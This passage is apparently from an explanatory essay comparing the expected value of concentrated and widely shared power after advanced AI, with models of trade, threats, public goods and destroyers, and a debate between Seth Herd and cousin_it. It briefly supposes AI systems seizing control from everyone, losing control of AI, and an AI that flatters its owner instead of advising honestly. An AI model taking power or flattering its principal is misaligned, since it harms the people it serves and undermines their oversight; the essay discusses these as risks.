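An early deal that nobody can break is itself a form of lock-in, so if the parties sign it before they have reflected enough, it will preserve their mistakes. Waiting, however, could make a deal harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people might settle for fairly cheap goods if they bargained now, but that once they are very rich, they may care about every additional galaxy as much as the last. Lock-in could also happen without any deal, leaving later generations unable to reach a great future even if they all wanted to. If there is a 30% chance of a lock-in that makes the future worth 0.01, the expected value in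 the example falls from almost 1 to about 0.70.

Goldstein and Salib think this danger is smaller under liberal democracy. They argue that the standard argument for lock-in assumes one institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution has ever had. They note that elections, separated powers and individual rights all help to prevent such dominance. This is a good reason to expect less lock-in while those safeguards last, but AI might weaken them.

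Majority rule is another danger because voters can ban things that matter little to them and a great deal to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to most rich countries criminalising the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which they consider arguably not very harmful to society and highly valued by a minority. A future majority might similarly ban the experiences or kinds of mind that hold most of the potential value. If the best legal alternative produced a tenth as much value from the same resources, the future would be worth about 0.1 instead of almost 1. Goldstein and Salib answer that rights protect minorities from being swamped. But many countries with strong rights also have these drug laws, so rights would prevent such bans only if they covered things that most voters consider pointless or distasteful.

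Threats could do more damage than any of these failures, because they can make the future worse than extinction. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover pays, those resources go to something she considers worthless, and if she refuses, the animals may suffer. Suppose that people spend a share t of all resources on carrying out threats and put everything else to the best possible use. If a unit of resources spent on a threat does w times as much harm as it could have done good, then:

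value of the future = (1 − t) − w × t

If threats use 1% of resources and harms count the same as goods, the future is worth 0.98, a loss of two percentage points. If harms count 100 times as much, it is worth −0.01. MacAskill gives both cases, and tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. With those weights, and threats still using 1% of resources, the future is worth 0.95 to 0.89. But if threats use 10% of resources, a weight of 10 reduces its value to −0.10. So on MacAskill's weights, the future could still be great if threats are rare, but not if they are common. He and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

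The table below gives their judgements on whether trade would lead to a "mostly-great" future, meaning one worth at least 0.5. The answer depends on which moral view is correct. On some bounded views, goods and bads count separately, so once the value of the goods is near its upper limit, adding more goods cannot make up for the bads.

| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
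|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads count together, bads do not weigh heavily | likely | likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads count together, bads weigh heavily | unlikely | likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads count separately | unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | likely |
| Unbounded, bads do not weigh heavily | doubtful | doubtful |
| Unbounded, bads weigh heavily | unlikely | doubtful |

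Preventing threats solves most of the problem on bounded views, but not on unbounded views, of which the linear view is the main example.

### Why linear values leave little to trade

Suppose two groups each value every extra galaxy as much as the last, don't mind waiting, and want to fill the galaxies with different things. Whenever a galaxy changes hands, one group gains exactly what the other loses. If they split the universe equally, each gets a future worth 0.5 by its own standards, and swapping galaxies cannot improve on that.

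Even a use of resources that was almost perfect for both groups would only double the value each gets, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A hundredfold gain would require a use that was almost ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist. Trade is more promising for goods that everyone values a little, because many people can pool their resources to fund them, provided they can prevent free-riding.

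Similar values can make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Neither can offer the other much, but either could probably reach a deal with an environmentalist. Tomasik describes a more extreme case, in which someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would then be worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it, while a coin toss for all the matter would be worth half as much on average. This person would therefore rather gamble on getting everything than accept half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

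Goldstein and Salib object that the argument treats the total amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain by exchanging discoveries. Speed matters even to people who don't mind waiting, because more galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. So groups with linear values can have reasons to trade. But trade does little for a small group, because growth makes every share more productive without changing its size. If the group with the right values controls 1% of resources and better technology makes all resources 20% more productive, its contribution rises from 0.010 to 0.012.

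If the correct view is linear, the value of the future depends heavily on how much that view's supporters control before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the rough guess that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. That is 1% if one person in a thousand is altruistic, and 10% if one in a hundred is. These figures overstate the share who support the correct view if altruists disagree about what is good, since only some of them can be right.

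### The estimate of 5 to 10%

At the time of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill expected humanity, if it survived, to achieve under 1% of the possible value on average. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after analysing them in more depth.

He explains his reasons in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay. He thinks the chance that some people find the right values and trade with everyone else is enough to put the expected value "comfortably above 1%". This sets aside the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering, which he calls a big caveat. He thinks linear preferences, threats, and obstacles such as concentrated power and bans keep the expected value far below the maximum.

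A future that could be worth 0.90 might be worth much less on average, because several fairly likely conditions can be unlikely to hold together. Suppose that each of the five conditions for successful trade has an independent 60% chance of holding, and that the future is worth nothing if any of them fails. All five hold about 8% of the time, so the expected value is about 0.07. If each has an 80% chance instead, the expected value is about 0.29. MacAskill did not reach his estimate this way, and real failures would probably be neither independent nor total.

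The 5 to 10% is an average over all futures in which humanity survives, including some very good ones and many poor ones. A near-best future worth 0.90 is 9 to 18 times as valuable as this average. The average includes futures under human dictators, because MacAskill treats preventing concentrated power as a way to improve the futures in which humanity survives. If concentrated power is worse than shared power, the average for pluralistic futures alone should be somewhat higher. For example, if the overall average is 0.075 and regimes like the dozen's have a 20% probability and are worth 0.02, the other futures must average about 0.09.

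With these numbers, the dozen's regime falls 0.88 short of an ideal pluralistic future worth 0.90. But without the dozen, the future would still fall 0.81 short on average, which is 92% of that gap. We should expect their takeover to destroy only the remaining 0.07.

Shared power can fall far short of the ideal and still be the best choice. Goldstein and Salib write that this could be true of liberalism even if it achieved only 10% of the value physically possible, as long as no other institutions would do better. They compare two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals tries to seize power and has a 20% chance of steering society to a future worth 50% of the maximum. In the second, liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%. Only the first can reach 50%, but if failure is worth nothing, its expected value is 10%.

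### What people would lose under a kind ruler

So far, this section has treated shared power as valuable only as a means to good outcomes. 80,000 Hours lists things that people might lose even if the dozen rulers were kind. Most people would have no political power, which is unjust in itself on some philosophical views. The future would reflect a narrower range of values and ways of life, and many people think that diversity is also valuable for its own sake. There might be less moral reflection, because rulers could impose their current beliefs without questioning them. With such power, the Romans or the Victorians might have made their moral blind spots permanent.

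Of these, the injustice of excluding people from power is the clearest case of a loss on any baseline. If people have a right to a say in the decisions that shape their lives, the dozen violate it whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose AI systems would have taken control from everyone if the dozen had not. People would have no say in either future, so comparing the two shows no loss of political power, but the dozen would still be treating them unfairly. But as 80,000 Hours notes, some people value justice and political power only for their effects, such as preventing tyranny. On their view, people would not need political power under a benevolent dictator who could guarantee high welfare forever.

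How much diversity is lost depends more on the baseline. A pluralistic world might drift towards a single global culture, while a kind ruler might protect thousands of cultures. Diversity among those in power also makes conflict more likely, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out. But if the dozen forbid people to live by their own values, they may violate those people's rights, and that objection applies whatever the baseline.

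Whether concentrated power would harm moral reflection also depends on the alternative and on how much the rulers cared about ethics. But as 80,000 Hours points out, even rulers who reflected a great deal would draw on a narrow set of experiences and might miss insights that come from arguing with people unlike themselves.

These goods are hard to place on the 0 to 1 scale. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just process. If fairness is part of what makes a future valuable, a benevolent regime worth 0.80 on other grounds might be worth only 0.70 after a deduction for excluding nearly everyone. The baseline would also need a deduction for its own injustices. If rights instead limit what people may do to one another, no deduction captures the problem, because it would be wrong for the dozen to seize power even if their regime turned out to be worth more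 than the future it replaced.

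## Does spreading power raise the expected value of the future?

It is harder than it looks to show that the dozen's regime would be worth less, on average, than the future it replaced. Suppose that one person in ten would use power well, the rest would use it badly, and whoever ends up with power is chosen at random from humanity. A single ruler then has a 10% chance of using everything well. If a billion people hold equal shares instead, and each controls their own, about a tenth of them use their shares well. If a universe used well is worth 1 and one used badly is worth 0, the expected value is 0.10 in both cases.

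The same holds for any number of power holders N and any probability p that a random person would use power well:

expected share in good hands = p

variance of that share = p(1 − p) / N

The number of rulers, N, affects only the variance of the share. With p at 10%, the standard deviation is 0.30 for one ruler, about 0.09 for the dozen and almost zero for a billion people. So concentrating power makes the future riskier without lowering its expected value.

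In an August 2025 comment on Forethought's summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, OscarD agreed with Moorhouse and MacAskill that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views, but noted that it is also more likely to contain an unusually high fraction of such people. An estimate that includes only the first effect will overrate shared power.

The argument depends on the assumptions that power holders are random draws, that they neither trade nor pool their resources, and that value rises in proportion to the share of power held by those who would use it well. If any of these assumptions fails, spreading power can raise or lower the expected value.

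### Altruists, rivals and easygoers

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, drops the assumption that people don't trade. It uses MacAskill's model of three types of power holder. Altruists ("bodhisattvas" in the essay) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched cosmos. Easygoers would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

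After AI brings other galaxies within reach, an auction allocates them. Easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the altruists and rivals split them. If there are B altruists and R rivals with equal wealth, the future is worth B/(B + R). When power holders are independent random draws, with altruists at rate p and rivals at rate q, this gives:

expected value = [1 − (1 − p − q)^N] × p/(p + q)

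The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one power holder is an altruist or a rival. If at least one is, the altruists' expected share of the distant galaxies is p/(p + q). If every power holder is an easygoer, nobody uses those galaxies and the future is worth about 0.

The table below compares this with everyone keeping an equal share, in a world where one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival.

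| Power holders | Expected value with equal shares and no trade | Expected value if easygoers leave distant galaxies cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

The people are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from assuming that easygoers leave distant resources available for little in return. Suppose instead that they part with only a fraction c of their distant resources and waste the rest. The expected value is then a weighted average of the two columns, with weight c on the right-hand one. With a million power holders, it is 0.05 if c is 10% and about 0.005 if c is 1%. Even at 1%, shared power has about 50 times the expected value of a single ruler, who has nobody to trade with. But if there are no easygoers, p + q equals 1 and the formula gives p for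 every N, as in the variance argument.

The model pessimistically assumes that easygoing rulers would leave the distant galaxies empty, although they could let their subjects settle there while giving up almost nothing themselves. If a dozen easygoing rulers had a 10% chance of allowing this, and the altruists and rivals among their subjects then split the galaxies, the expected value of the regime would rise from 0.0012 to about 0.05. Shared power would then be ten times better, rather than about 400 times. But rulers who gave the galaxies away would no longer be making all the important decisions, so most of this value would come from ending their monopoly on power.

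### How many power holders are enough

The answer depends on how rare altruists are. Forethought multiplies three rough guesses: 0.1% to 50% of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, 10% to 50% of those reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

If a quarter of people are altruists and another quarter are rivals, a dozen power holders would do almost as well as a billion, with an expected value just under 0.50. If each type makes up one person in a million, even 10,000 power holders would produce an expected value of only about 0.01. Because the shares of altruists and rivals are uncertain across many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders adds roughly the same expected value, until the gains stop at around 100,000 to a million power holders.

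The share of people who are rivals limits how high the expected value can rise as power spreads. Forethought expects rivals to be roughly as common as altruists, since both types need unusual ambitions for distant galaxies. But if one person in ten is a rival and only one in 10,000 is an altruist, the expected value levels off at about 0.001, and a few dozen power holders are enough to get nearly all of it. In that world, a single ruler would destroy 90% of the value of shared power, but the absolute loss would be only 0.0009.

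All these numbers are based on the assumption that power holders are independent draws, but people who seize power together usually aren't. The dozen might all come from one company or administration. If they shared exactly the same values, they would count as one draw, and their expected value in the table would fall from 0.0012 to 0.0001.

Shared power can have the same problem. People have strong incentives to conform, as Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise*. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a billion people took their values from 100 equally large traditions, the model would give them about 0.01, the same as 100 independent power holders. So the number of people who have power can be much larger than the number of chances a society has to get ethics right.

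### When value is not proportional to power

OscarD's own answer to the variance argument was that greater variance is bad if value is a concave function of the share of power in good hands, meaning that each additional share adds less value than the one before. Having 10% of power in good hands would then be less than ten times as good as having 1%. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had intended to make this argument.

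Suppose that value is the square root of the share of power in good hands, and that one person in a hundred would use power well. A single ruler has a 1% chance of producing a future worth 1, so the expected value is 0.01. If a billion people share power equally, almost certainly about 1% of it is in good hands, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.10. A dozen rulers come in between, at about 0.03. The average share in good hands is the same in all three cases, but the first few per cent add the most value, and good people reliably hold that much only when power is widely shared.

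Trade is one reason to expect this shape. In the altruist model, each additional galaxy adds the same value, yet altruists with a ten-thousandth of all power get half of the distant galaxies if their rivals have the same amount of power. Doubling the altruists' power raises their share only to two thirds. A moral view with diminishing returns is another reason, but Moorhouse warned in the same exchange that such views tend to be more sensitive to bads than to goods, and that if a single actor can do great harm, bads may grow with the number of power holders much as goods do.

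Value could also curve the other way, with most of it depending on people with the right values holding nearly all the power. Suppose that, on the correct moral view, a future is worthless if it contains some terrible practice, such as keeping conscious digital minds in servitude. Suppose also that one person in ten cares enough to stop the practice, and that stopping it takes 90% of all power. A single ruler then has a 10% chance of ending it, while a billion people with equal power have almost no chance unless the tenth who care can persuade or pay the others. Under these assumptions, concentrated power has the higher expected value.

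Societies with shared power have ended terrible practices before, but according to Forethought, much of that progress came from people who organised on their own behalf. This will not help those who cannot organise. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot strike or protest. Developers could also design digital minds never to complain, whatever their condition.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

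If rivals are common, a handful of altruists can't buy much. People who want incompatible things may still share a weaker wish, and they could pay for that together. MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, writing for Forethought, use the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants it benefits when it comes about, including those who paid nothing.

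In their example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, and places no value on other people's simulations. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations. But if they all agree to create civilisations, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilisations. This makes everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

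To find the number of people such a deal needs, write person i's utility as:

u_i = x_i + m × y

- x_i is what person i spends on private goals.
- y is what everyone together spends on the shared good.
- m is the value of a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of private spending.

If N people each move one unit from private goals to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains m × N. The deal is worthwhile only if N ≥ 1/m. If m is one thousandth, a thousand people would break even, while the dozen would get back 0.012 units for each unit they gave up. Forethought guesses that m lies between one millionth and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, the probability that a deal would be worthwhile is about 18% for the dozen, 50% for a thousand people, and practically 100% for a million.

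A second example shows that having many people is not enough to produce a deal. In this example, there is $100 trillion to spend. People have basic needs, which become less urgent as they are met, and they value private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
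| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Ten billion people who act separately fund no more of the shared good than a dictator does, because each would like to keep their own money and let the others pay. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. One stubborn person can block a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, while a contract that needs 90% gives each person a reason to hope that enough others will sign. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore prefers widely shared power under a government that can tax people for the goods they vote for.

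Shared power without coordination can be worse than dictatorship. Suppose that private spending and shared goods both have diminishing returns, with each person's utility equal to √x + 0.1√y, where x is that person's private spending and y is total spending on the shared good. Solving Forethought's equations for 1,000 people shows that the shared good gets about 0.001% of all resources if they act separately, 1% under a dictator and 91% if they act together. The dictator funds more of the good than the uncoordinated thousand because extra private spending adds less utility when one person has all the resources than when a thousand people split them. Still, if the thousand have just over a 1% chance of acting together, shared power funds more of the good on average.

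Other preferences further weaken the case for spreading power. If people want a fixed amount for themselves, a dictator takes that amount only once and may leave more for the shared good than a large coordinated group would. If people always give the same fraction of their resources to good causes, whatever those resources can achieve, then neither sharing power nor coordinating makes any difference. People today behave rather like this, since they seldom give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective.

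The shared good also has to be worth having. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which Forethought considers harmful, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless. They might also prefer a deal with fewer people. Someone who values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as a benefit to everyone gains more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people.

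In theory, even a dictator could have a reason to fund shared goods. The argument, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, is that the universe, or a wider multiverse, may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as the dictator does. If the dictator chose a good that all of them valued, that would be evidence that they were choosing it too, so the dictator could count their contributions among the benefits of the choice. Forethought notes that the distribution of power on Earth would then matter much less. But the argument works only for a ruler who accepts a contested theory of rational choice and thinks that enough distant beings reason the same way.

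### Who ends up with power

The variance argument also fails if power holders are not random draws, even without trade or coordination. OscarD and Forethought share 80,000 Hours' concern that people who seize power tend to be worse than average. If 10% of people would use power well but only 4% of those who seize it would, the expected value is 0.04 under a usurper and 0.10 under equal sharing. Rulers might improve through reflection, but in this example they would have to become two and a half times as likely to use power well to close the gap.

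But power is rarely shared equally, and founders, investors and elected officials are not a random sample of the public either. If 6% of the people who held most of the power in a pluralistic future would use it well, seizure would reduce the expected value by a third rather than by 60%. Anyone arguing from selection effects therefore has to compare the people who would seize power with those who would otherwise have held it, not with an average member of the public.

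### Fragile values and power laws

So far, each person either uses power well or does not, and p might be one in ten or one in a million. But p could be far smaller. Writers on AI risk worry about value fragility, the possibility that if two agents have even slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be worth little to the other. The usual example is a system that maximises only paperclips, but the reasoning could also apply between humans.

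Dividing power among many agents would not obviously help. If one AI fills its region with paperclips and others fill theirs with staples and drawing pins, someone who values none of these is no better off than if paperclips had filled every region. Having more agents raises the chance that one of them has the right values, but if the match has to be nearly exact, that chance may remain very small. Suppose that one person in a trillion would count as an altruist and one in a trillion as a rival. The altruist model then gives eight billion power holders an expected value of about 0.008. That is far more than under a single ruler, but both values are close to 0.

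Competition might stop anyone from pursuing their goals to such extremes, and groups that constantly interact might create something healthier than a set of private empires. But neither possibility explains why the result would be good by the standards of someone whose values had no power. A better reason for doubt is that the fragility of value depends on hard optimisation towards different targets. Two people with similar ideas of a good life would choose much the same things from a limited set of options, and if a near miss is worth 0.3 rather than nothing, rulers and peoples with ordinary human values could all do fairly well.

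Value might instead follow a power law, so that a few of the things people want are many orders of magnitude more valuable than all the rest. For example, if pleasure is what matters, a computer designed to produce it might produce vastly more than a human brain does with the same amount of matter, and few people want to fill galaxies with such computers. Suppose one person in 10,000 wants the best use of resources, worth 1, and everyone else wants things worth a millionth as much. Without trade, the future is worth about 0.0001 on average whether one person rules or billions do, because the majority's choices add almost no value.

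But a power law makes trade far more valuable, because a majority content with the Milky Way would leave nearly everything else to the one in 10,000. A cautious estimate is the chance that such trade succeeds times the share of resources that ends up with people who want the best things. A 10% chance and a 50% share gives 0.05. So a power law can put plural and concentrated futures equally close to 0, or make the difference between them enormous.

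It is also unclear that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. On views with strongly diminishing returns, they cannot be. If value depends on what people would care about after reflection, the future loses nothing by lacking exotic goods that nobody would ever care about. And even if only a narrow range of futures is very good, reaching one may still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The question is then how many power holders would aim for a very good future.

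### How far people overrate pluralism

The charge is right about the size of the benefit when people argue as if successful trade were the normal result of sharing power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a million power holders trade as in the altruist model, and an 80% chance that everyone keeps an equal share. If altruists and rivals each make up one in 10,000 of them, shared power is worth 0.10 on average. Someone who took successful trade for granted would put it at 0.50 and overstate the absolute loss from the dozen's takeover about fivefold. But the proportional loss is over 99% on either calculation, because the dozen's takeover is worth almost nothing.

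The charge is also right about the direction if power holders never trade or coordinate and seizing power does not select for worse people. Shared power would then be favoured only if value is concave, and on some moral views it is convex. But for the charge to hold in general, trade would have to be almost impossible, since even a small chance of it makes the average value under shared power differ from the average under concentrated power.

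These models give much less support to spreading power as widely as possible. In the altruist model, going from 12 power holders to 10,000 raises the expected value from 0.0012 to 0.43, while going from a million to eight billion adds nothing. Forethought puts the best number at 10,000 to a million, assuming power holders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The possibility that some actors would destroy value lowers that number, but Forethought's overall guess is that the best number is higher than the models suggest, because they leave out unfairness, selection effects and diminishing returns. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important, more so than preventing diffuse kinds of concentration such as rising wealth inequality. The case for giving all eight billion people a say will need to rest more on fairness than on the chance of finding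 another altruist.

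## The dangers of widely distributed AI as a reason to lower the baseline

Each new power holder might be an altruist, but might also be someone who would use a superintelligent AI to design a plague. The models in which shared power does well assume that power holders stay at peace long enough to trade, and that many of them remain when they do. Some critics doubt both assumptions. If they are right, expected pluralism is worth less than those models imply, and the dozen's takeover destroys less value.

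Suppose that shared power produces a future worth 0.15 if it lasts peacefully, and that the dozen's regime is worth 0.05. Compared with lasting peace, the takeover destroys 0.10. But suppose shared power has only a 50% chance of lasting peacefully. There is a 20% chance of a permanent arms race, which leaves a future worth 0.05, a 20% chance that rivals fight until one of them controls everything, which leaves a future worth 0.02, and a 10% chance that somebody's weapon kills everyone. The average is 0.089, so the takeover destroys about 0.04. A world controlled by one winner is no longer pluralistic, but it belongs in this average because it could happen if the dozen fail.

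### How shared power could break down

Cheap weapons are the main worry. Governments once controlled cryptography because of its military importance, but it spread everywhere once computing power became cheap. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI systems able to design weapons will spread similarly, because better algorithms keep making them cheaper to train. The danger exists even if AI stays under human control. Nielsen (2025) argues that the more basic problem is the power that superintelligent AI gives its users, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies.

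Defenders might not keep up with attackers. In the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix points out that launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. Felix also doubts that deterrence would work, since it becomes less reliable as more parties are armed. A handful of governments may all want to survive a nuclear war, but if millions of people had comparable weapons, some would not care whether they survived.

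Competition could also make developers careless. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that fragmentation shifts an industry's fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

However, rivals do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if it is far ahead. The risk rises more slowly as this gap grows, so pausing reduces it less when the gap is already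 large. This suggests that rivals should agree to slow down early.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. These two models are therefore better evidence about the United States and China, or two leading companies, than about a world where millions of people own very powerful AI.

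### Herd's case for a secure ruler

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, thinks wide distribution of AI would be riskier than a single ruler. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he gives a 90 to 99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one person gains secure control of superintelligent AI. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10% for the people most likely to gain such control. These are personal estimates, not based on data or a formal model, and Herd says he is very uncertain.

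Herd argues that past rulers behaved badly largely because of their circumstances. They feared violent overthrow, competed for scarce resources and relied on advisers who lied to them. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligent AI would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people feel more empathy than sadism, so even slight goodwill would be enough, and that centuries of security and reflection would make most rulers better. He expects a small cooperative group to be safer still, because averaging its members' wishes would dilute the worst member's.

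Herd compares widely distributed AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon, since its owner could use it to invent new weapons or build more powerful AI. Everyone else would need a defence against every such weapon. Preventing people from developing them would take such pervasive surveillance that whoever ran it would hold concentrated power anyway. He also doubts that several rivals would stay roughly equal for long, because the leader would probably sabotage the others. He finds it fairly plausible, though, that the United States and China could advance side by side because nuclear deterrence would restrain them.

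People who accept Herd's odds can still reach different verdicts, depending on how much they think a good future is worth. Herd counts an outcome as good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would broadly approve of it, but such a future might be worth only 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a horrible future worth −1, and otherwise the future is good. The ruler's expected value is then about 0.24 if good futures are worth 0.30 on average, but slightly below zero if they are worth 0.05.

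Herd's verdict also depends on his baseline. He allows that the outcomes he considers good might be a moral tragedy compared with the best ones, but calls them an enormous victory compared with failure. He thinks the risk of losing control of AI grows with the number of developers. Without that risk, he would be undecided between concentrated and distributed power. He would rather slow down or pause AI development than accept either.

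### The case against relying on a ruler's goodwill

Herd's essay grew out of a debate with the LessWrong user cousin_it, who thinks that many AI systems owned by many people offer a much better chance of a good future. cousin_it's main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his rule in the Congo was horrific. The ruler was the same in both places, so cousin_it attributes the difference to how little power the Congolese had over him.

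Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to exploit anyone. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, who still fared terribly. Herd attributes this to the settlers' desire for land, which would matter less to a ruler with whole galaxies. Even so, such a ruler might prefer to fill the space with creatures he liked better than humans, and humans could not stop him.

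A more damaging objection is that the AI might not be an honest adviser. According to cousin_it, rulers want AI that obeys without second-guessing them, and an AI that flattered its owner could help him lose touch with reality. Herd thinks that a superintelligent AI would probably flatter its owner only if asked to, and that most rulers would be too proud to ask. But he concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with sycophants and avoid people who raise difficult questions. Herd's optimism depends on a ruler continuing to listen to criticism for centuries, even though nobody could force him to.

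Another critic told Herd that the argument was wishful thinking, because someone who hurts people for a small profit is already evil and would not become good if the profit were removed. Herd answered that he had never called concentrated power safe, and that having more empathy than sadism is enough for a good future on average.

As for weapons, cousin_it expects defences to improve along with attacks. One person's AI could cure a virus that someone else made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He expects larger weapons to be easier to detect, and leaves them to powerful actors with the strongest AI. This is a significant concession, because his preferred world still has a few actors with far more powerful AI than everyone else. But he rejects leaving ordinary people with no AI of their own.

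### Does limiting dangerous AI require concentrated power?

A reader commenting on a forum version of the 80,000 Hours profile made a more careful case for concentration. If AI makes it cheap to build weapons that nobody can defend against, someone has to limit who can use the most capable systems. Whoever enforces those limits must be stronger than anyone who might resist, and will have to watch more people and places as training gets cheaper. The reader concluded that some concentration of power, perhaps a great deal, is necessary.

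Hadshar agreed that some concentration was probably necessary, and perhaps a lot, though she was unsure. She suggested that people could instead distribute power while building society's resilience to AI-enabled attacks. She thought this would fail if some actors had far more capable AI than others. If capabilities were fairly even, people might be able to build defensive enclaves.

The reader doubted that resilience would be enough. Defenders would need a defence against every weapon that a superintelligent AI could easily design, including mirror life. These organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, might evade natural defences. Restricting the ingredients for such weapons could require monitoring every laboratory on Earth. Releasing a powerful model is also irreversible, so even if resilience eventually worked, somebody would have to restrict access until the defences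 were in place.

That last point is persuasive even for someone who is optimistic about defence. But the argument supports only concentrated enforcement, which is much less than concentrated AI power as defined here. Inspectors who can shut down an illegal training run do not need to decide what people value, how they divide up space or who governs them. The reader recognised this and argued that the important question was how to widen political control over a small number of AI systems. One suggestion was for a legislature to vote on the systems' priorities, and another was for the systems to consult digital representatives of all voters.

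Citizens' political control might be fragile if they cannot enforce it. A reply to Felix's post argues that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let peasants kill knights, and that they will lose it if they can no longer threaten the powerful. On this view, cheap weapons are partly a safeguard. But China had gunpowder from the ninth century and remained a monarchy for about a thousand years, so weapons alone do not produce democracy. Protecting the right to vote by giving everyone the means to kill millions would also be very dangerous.

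### Adding destroyers to the model

Forethought adds people it calls destroyers to the altruist and rival model. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to grab space, or trigger a physical process that destroys the universe. The model assumes that one destroyer is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero. If each of N power holders independently has a probability d of being a destroyer, then:

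chance that no destroyer is present = (1 − d)^N

The table below shows what happens if one person in a million is a destroyer and, as before, one in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Power holders | Chance of no destroyer | Expected value without destroyers in the model | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
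| 100,000 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Destroyers barely affect the case for having 10,000 power holders rather than a dozen. A million would still do far better than a dozen, but ten million would do worse. But nobody knows the real value of d. Forethought's "wild guess" is that it lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Averaged over that range, the chance of having no destroyer is about 91% with 10,000 power holders and 44% with a million.

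Forethought's author also thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could destroy so much. The most plausible way would be to do it secretly in a distant part of space, but others would probably see the danger coming. They could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to do such things. If s is the probability that a single destroyer could succeed, the expected value without destroyers has to be multiplied by:

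1 − s + s × (1 − d)^N

If s is 10%, the expected value with a million power holders is 0.47 rather than 0.18, and with eight billion it is still 0.45. The number of power holders therefore matters much less if society can stop most destroyers. If s is close to 100%, giving everyone such power would be disastrous.

### Governed pluralism and unrestricted spread

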